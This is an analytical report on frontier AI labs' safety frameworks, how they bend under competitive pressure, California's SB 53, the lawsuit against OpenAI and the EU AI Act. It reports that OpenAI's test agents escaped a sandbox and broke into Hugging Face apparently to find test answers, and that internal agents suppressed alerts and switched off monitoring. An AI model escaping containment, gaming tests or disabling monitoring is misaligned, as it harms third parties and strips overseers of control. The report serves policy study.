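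The first condition gives less protection than it seems to, because the more harm a careless rival already makes possible, the less OpenAI adds by becoming careless too. Suppose one poorly guarded model gives terrorists a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. A second model that offers much the same help might raise this to 11 percent, and OpenAI could reasonably call the increase small, as could each company that followed. This reasoning is fairly sound for misuse, since an attacker needs only one model, but much weaker for the danger that a company loses control of its own AI. If two companies each run an independent 10 percent risk of that, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 percent.

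OpenAI also considers rivals' conduct in its ordinary release decisions. Before leadership decides whether to release a High model, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the committee considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. OpenAI set the three conditions for changing its requirements, but did not repeat them for this case-by-case judgment. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

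By August 2026, OpenAI had found evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which increases the computing power they need by roughly 20 percent. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked these safeguards to the pace of its development.

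That is a considerable compliance burden for a company in a race, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards rather than look for an excuse to loosen them. But it did so after a breach. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had also written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting it, although Astra might already have crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed it.

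### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's precautions kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, calls this a commitment to pause.

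Anthropic's commitment to its required safeguards was never quite unconditional. In a footnote to the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company reserved the right to lower them if another company passed a threshold for dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

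Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the general commitment. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but it dropped the commitment because it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for.

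Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

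Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is largest for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including its own staff and hackers backed by a major state, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends showing that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, tests of its models' behavior, and published Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee that it will meet the standard it recommends.

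Anthropic did keep some promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
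| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these situations covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case that led Anthropic to change the policy. In such a race, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause. In the first situation, a leading company is cautious only while it keeps its lead, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

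The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor. If there were four competitors, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of containing the risk, the chance that all four contained it would be only 66 percent. One careless company would be enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so its position is much like that of a company in the assurance game.

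A model counts as highly capable here if it passes Anthropic's threshold for automated research. It passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic adjusted this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, a model does not pass if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. Anthropic says that it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and that this has been hard to define. Anthropic has to follow the rule and also decides when it applies.

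Anthropic can also justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. If it relies on this argument while the risk from the industry is high, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Unlike OpenAI, which promises to stay more protective than the careless rival, Anthropic sets no such minimum for this argument, but it requires a fuller explanation and higher-level approval.

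Both companies deal with legal duties in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU AI Act. A company cannot exempt itself from a statute the way it can from its own policy.

### Broader conditions at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 had a looser condition than OpenAI's. The company recommended some precautions for the whole industry, reasoning that they would do society little good unless every relevant developer took them. It said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. When it announced that version, Google DeepMind (2025) called on all frontier developers to work together on stronger security. The condition is closer to an appeal for a common rule than to OpenAI's exception, but it gave the company more freedom because Google DeepMind did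 not specify how far others would have to fall short.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the framework's higher security standard against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, but found that it still relied on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

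Meta's 2025 framework included a comparison with rivals in its definition of risk. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so help that attackers could already get elsewhere did not count in the same way. If a competitor released a dangerous model, Meta's next model could fall below the threshold without Meta having to invoke an exception.

### The record on earlier promises

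In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included outside testing, public reporting and securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Nine more companies had joined by mid-2024.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was slightly over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have protected its models and had good reasons to keep its security private. But precautions that rivals cannot see do not assure them that a company is complying.

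At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies have done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The signatories also agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise had no exception for careless rivals, so later clauses that depend on what rivals do are hard to reconcile with it, although the companies set the thresholds themselves.

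In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a company with a vague policy would score poorly even if its engineers were careful.

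The promise to report publicly is easier to check. Companies publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls this a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

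OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, released Grok 4 in July and published its system card about six weeks later. In the meantime, an adviser to the company said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

Google's and OpenAI's explanations resemble what Yew and colleagues call avoision, since each company put its product in a category with lighter duties. The explanations may also have been true. GPT-4.1 was arguably not OpenAI's most capable model, but customers could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro while its model card was missing. Neither company blamed a careless rival, so companies can fall short of commitments like these even when they have no clause about rivals to invoke.

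### Whether the conditions do more harm than good

Critics fear that if safety policies depend on what rivals do, one company's carelessness will allow all the others to be careless too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some of them concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

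The order of events gives this reading some support. Anthropic had its footnote by 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted conditions in early 2025, and Anthropic went much further in 2026. The companies may have developed the idea independently, since they all faced the same problem. Even so, the industry's most cautious promise became weaker without a careless rival forcing the change.

Anthropic had also relaxed the policy for reasons unrelated to competitors. On May 14, 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it released the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that those few hardly affected the level of risk. That may be right, but a commitment is not very binding if the company can change it just before it takes effect.

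Defenders answer that a modest promise is better than a stricter one that nobody will keep. On this view, Anthropic's old policy would have failed when it was most needed, with a dangerous model ready and rivals close behind. The Anthropic employee who led the revision argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The employee also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and hopes that other companies will make similar changes.

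The defenders have some evidence from a goal that Anthropic set under the new policy in February 2026 and says it has met. The company wanted its internal testers to be at least as good at getting around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would achieve this by January 2027, but it reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it succeeded in October 2026. However, it graded its own work, and meeting the goal did not require it to delay a model. The success suggests that realistic goals can motivate a company, but it is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if safety required a delay.

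The claim that unilateral restraint lets less careful companies take the lead is harder to test. One company's restraint lowers the risk in Gan's model, but the companies in that model are all equally careful, and the defenders' argument depends on rivals being less careful. People disagree about whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and every company has an interest in believing itself more careful than the others.

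*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), gives a further reason for a careful company to stay in front. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", good practices attract recruits, and competitors copy them so as not to lose talent. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, and reports that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but it fits the spread of safety frameworks from Anthropic to at least 11 other companies, which the Seoul agreement also encouraged. If companies copy each other this way, they can presumably copy a weaker promise too.

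OpenAI paused training in August 2026, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay proactive and not a response to an incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Critics who expected companies to make no sacrifices without a binding promise were too pessimistic. Defenders who thought a company could not realistically slow down alone were also partly wrong, at least about delays of a few weeks.

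Amodei has proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own trial of the idea, which applies only to Anthropic, lasts 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more a company might accept if its rivals had to do the same.

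## California's SB 53 and the allegations against OpenAI

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. Companies can still do this under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), but they must follow whatever policy they currently have. The law took effect at the start of 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it.

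### What the law requires

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any company that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties and all of its fines apply only to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

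A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it then does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the dangers of models it uses only internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The law does not specify the thresholds or the safeguards. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

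There are also several reporting duties:

- When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve for this.
- Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use.
- It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

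The incident reports and the summaries of internal risk are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot check whether a company has filed them. The office must publish anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. This protection could be important for detecting violations, because employees can see things that no published document contains.

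Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how to count violations. If a company skips four required assessments for one model, that could be one violation or four.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the release as part of an effort to win back the lead in AI coding.

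The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said the framework required special safeguards for a model with this rating. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a High cyber rating calls for these safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

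The parties disagree about what OpenAI's framework meant and what the model could do. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should either have admitted that it did not follow its plan or updated the plan before the release. To assess the model's abilities, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's assessment but does not settle the matter, since the benchmarks may measure something quite different from the autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

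The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to comply with the framework, so it may help OpenAI less than it seems. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, an honest misreading would not automatically excuse OpenAI, though it could reduce the fine by making the violation less severe.

OpenAI could apparently have avoided the dispute by changing a sentence in its framework before the release and publishing a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. If OpenAI did violate the law, saving money is an unlikely motive, because an amendment would have cost almost nothing. Carelessness or haste seems more likely, and haste is to be expected when companies are racing each other.

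### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the policy that SB 53 requires. The framework also covers OpenAI's models under the EU AI Act. In the framework, OpenAI says that it will assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It assigns the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier has its own safeguards.

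The Midas Project said in September that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. Forlini also found no mention of the tiers in the models' system cards.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements." OpenAI had assessed all these models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

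OpenAI seems to be treating the May document as a guide to its existing practices. The two frameworks differ in what they cover, which weakens this as a defense. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, which SB 53 lists as a source of catastrophic risk and OpenAI had been warning about since the summer.

If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it would have followed its framework but would still have had to publish summaries of the assessments that concerned catastrophic risk. If it never assigned them, it would have to argue that the May document did not require it to. The September allegation is stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether a system card includes a risk tier, while the February dispute depended on an ambiguous sentence and a capability that is hard to measure. No court has ruled on either allegation.

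Publishing four ratings takes little work, so the omission needs some explanation. Possibly nobody at OpenAI connected the new document to the process for writing system cards. Another possibility is that a high tier for loss of control would have required safeguards, so complying could have delayed a release. There is no public evidence that this was the reason.

### The attack on Hugging Face

During these disputes, OpenAI had the kind of accident that the lawmakers behind SB 53 had worried about. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's account in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging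 Face hack*, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents got into five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The state later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

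Calvin told KQED that the incident was the first major case in which a highly capable model escaped its test environment and harmed a third party. But the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. There are four kinds:

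| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No reported injuries, and the agents' target was Hugging Face |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Far fewer than 50 casualties, and no reported damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
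| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind fits the episode most closely. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. The state would still have needed to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, not just that they escaped unnoticed, and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

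A later episode looks like a better fit. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, as the state noted in its lawsuit. Because incident reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one with the state.

A serious near miss can therefore fall outside the reporting duty, even though near misses can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. The rest of SB 53 still applied to the attack. If OpenAI's framework promised particular precautions for internal testing and the company did not take them, that could be a violation whether or not the attack was reportable.

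Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Eight members of Congress from California had urged him to consider that the concerns behind the broader bill were "hypothetical." State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now calls the choice of the narrower law a mistake.

### What the attorney general has done

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly taken up the Midas Project's allegations. When Nolan asked about the first allegation in February, Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office did open a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. It said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves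 Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability."

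That last allegation is about competitive pressure, but it is the state's account of OpenAI's motives, not a finding. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's charge that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri said OpenAI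 had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. If the state is right, even a regulator with subpoena power can struggle to find out what happened inside a frontier company, and less conspicuous violations must be even harder to detect.

Bonta's choice of laws is understandable. SB 53 caps each fine at $1 million, and the attack did not count as a reportable incident. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. He is also asking for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

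The penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 between them. If it decided that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each one, they would owe $5 billion.

The state could perhaps still use SB 53 in the case by arguing that violating it is unfair competition. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place. The complaint does allege that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies.

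### What a $1 million fine is worth

SB 53 fixes one part of the expected penalty, the maximum fine, which is easy to compare with the money at stake.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. OpenAI's chief financial officer said in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, which is probably well below the current one, OpenAI would take in $1 million every 26 minutes, or about $385 million a week.

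A company that delays a new model for a week keeps selling its old ones, so it loses only the revenue the new model would have added. At the rate above, if a new model would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 0.26 percent, a week's delay would cost the company $1 million, as much as the largest fine for one violation.

If the new model would add 2 percent, the delay costs $7.7 million. If a company that skips a required safeguard has a 10 percent chance of a sanction, its expected fine is $100,000. Waiting would be cheaper only if the company expected a sanction to bring at least $76 million in other losses. Even if detection were certain, the fine would equal only about an eighth of the cost of the delay.

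Even if a court treated each of the four missing tiers for each of the three releases as a separate violation, OpenAI would owe at most $12 million, a little over five hours of revenue at the same rate. These figures also leave out the first-mover advantage. Releasing a week earlier might determine which company's coding tool a large customer adopts, and the customer may then stay for years.

The fine is better suited to duties that are inexpensive to meet. Publishing a risk tier that OpenAI has already worked out might take a few days of staff time, and an expected fine of $100,000 could be enough to make that worthwhile. SB 53 may therefore be reasonably good at getting companies to publish documents but much worse at getting them to delay a release.

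Other states have done little to change this. When California passed SB 53, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* contrasted California's weakened provisions with the stiff fines in New York's bill, the RAISE Act, which were then up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before the governor signed the bill in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to lower these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is now the same as California's, and its maximum for later violations is three times that amount.

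Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A company that broke the same promise under all three laws might owe a fine in each state. But even ten fines at New York's higher rate would come to only $30 million, about four hours of Anthropic's revenue. (EU fines are a different matter, because they can rise with a company's worldwide revenue.)

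### Whether reputation and lawsuits make up the difference

If fines are this small, most of the deterrence has to come from a company's other potential losses. OpenAI's behavior in August 2026 suggests that it can. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Fear of a $1 million fine can hardly explain these measures, but concern about another accident, customers and lawsuits can, as can the consciences of the people involved.

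The lawsuit adds to these losses. An order to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more than any fine under SB 53, and a court could require changes that slow the company down. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over alleged harm to children and other users of ChatGPT, so the company also has reason to worry about how judges and juries will see its conduct.

However, these pressures all followed visible harm. A missing assessment usually hurts nobody in the short run, and customers who want the best coding model may never hear about it. The Midas Project's first allegation brought bad publicity, but OpenAI released three more models without publishing the tiers it later described. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the publicity affected anything else.

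A company may also expect reputational losses to fall on the whole industry, as in the two-company example. The more the public blames AI in general for an accident, the less any one company gains from its own good record. Pusateri's reply that every major lab faces the same challenge may be true, but a company that wanted to spread the blame would naturally say this too.

The risk of lawsuits and reputational damage probably adds enough deterrence to stop a company from doing something it expects to end in a public disaster. It adds much less against a shortcut that will most likely stay hidden or do no harm, which is where a regulator's fine would be most useful.

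### Whether the law rewards vague promises

SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own rules, so they can reduce their risk of a fine by writing rules that are hard to break. Johnston told Forlini, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

A company that makes a clear promise can face a larger expected penalty than one that makes a vague promise, even if both behave the same way. For example, two companies might each stand to lose $50 million, including the fine, from a proven violation. The first promises not to release a model until outside testers have finished a list of tests. If it breaks this promise, the state might have a 50 percent chance of proving it, so its expected penalty is $25 million. The second promises to "consider outside input where appropriate." The state has perhaps a 5 percent chance of proving that it did not, so its expected penalty is $2.5 million,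 a tenth of the first company's.

SB 53 is therefore only partly a common rule. It requires every large developer to publish a framework and be honest about it, but the limits in those frameworks differ by company. A careful company that writes strict limits takes on a legal risk that a careless rival avoids. Under competitive pressure, this gives the careful company a reason to loosen its wording, even if it doesn't intend to change its practices.

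The 30-day rule makes revision even easier, because a company can change its framework, release a model under the new version and wait up to a month to explain the change publicly. It must justify the change, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

There are some limits to how vague a company can be. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, and the attorney general could argue that a framework with an empty passage on one of them is not a "compliant document." Critics can also compare versions and notice when a promise disappears. The law requires a published justification, which journalists and employees can examine and did not always get when frameworks were voluntary.

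The evidence on what companies have done is mixed. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, as the argument about vagueness would predict. But Anthropic's stated reason was competition, and the timing alone does not show that the law played a part. OpenAI did the opposite in May, when it published a framework with four named dangers and numbered tiers. That precision made it easy for the Midas Project to accuse the company in September. If OpenAI's lawyers conclude that the tiers were a mistake, the next version may well be less specific.

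A regulator could remove the incentive by setting some minimum requirements itself, such as which dangers every company must assess and publish. The legislature would then have to update the list as the technology changes, although part of the case for SB 53 was that companies know more about their models than legislators do. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, expects the way California implements the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

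### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. A month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards." *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) also presents the request as a reversal.

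OpenAI proposed two main changes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Companies would have to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The first change would directly address what went wrong in July. Neither would raise the $1 million fine, so a company tempted to skip the monitoring would still weigh the same fine against what it would gain.

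Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI because established companies can afford the staff, technology and committees, while smaller ones would fall further behind. OpenAI had made much the same point a year earlier when it opposed state rules, writing to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs and that "early-stage teams often cannot."

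The objection is weak for real start-ups, at least while SB 53 keeps its present thresholds, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of the law. Kimura's argument depends on the requirements eventually reaching more companies. It is stronger for a company just above the threshold that is trying to catch up, since monitoring takes a larger share of its budget.

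OpenAI also stood to gain an advantage over comparable rivals. It had already decided to pay for extra monitoring, so a law requiring the same of everyone would cost it little more while raising costs for any rival that had not. A company that cared only about profit would want such a law once it had started paying, as would a company that sincerely wanted safer development but could not afford to be the only one paying for it. OpenAI's request is equally consistent with both motives, and Kimura himself said the rule could protect OpenAI's position and still be necessary.

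## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a frontier company, 3 percent can be more than $1 billion, while California can fine a company at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The EU rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. By early December 2026 it had not fined anyone under them.

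### What companies must do

The rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* offers a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video.

Under *Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it, a company that supplies such a model must:

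- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request;
- tell businesses that build products on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

These duties mostly involve paperwork. The Act adds heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, and it can designate other models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but it can argue that its model is not capable enough to count.

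A company must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on. The risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

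Under the AI Act, a company cannot lighten its duty to reduce systemic risks by promising less, as it can under SB 53. The Act does not specify how much reduction is enough, but the Commission and the courts have the final say.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, spent the first year talking with companies about compliance. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if they are not enough.

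The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request documents and information. Under *Article 91* in the Commission's text, a request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it.

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These commitments bind only that company, so a company in a close race has a reason to resist such a settlement unless its rivals accept similar terms.

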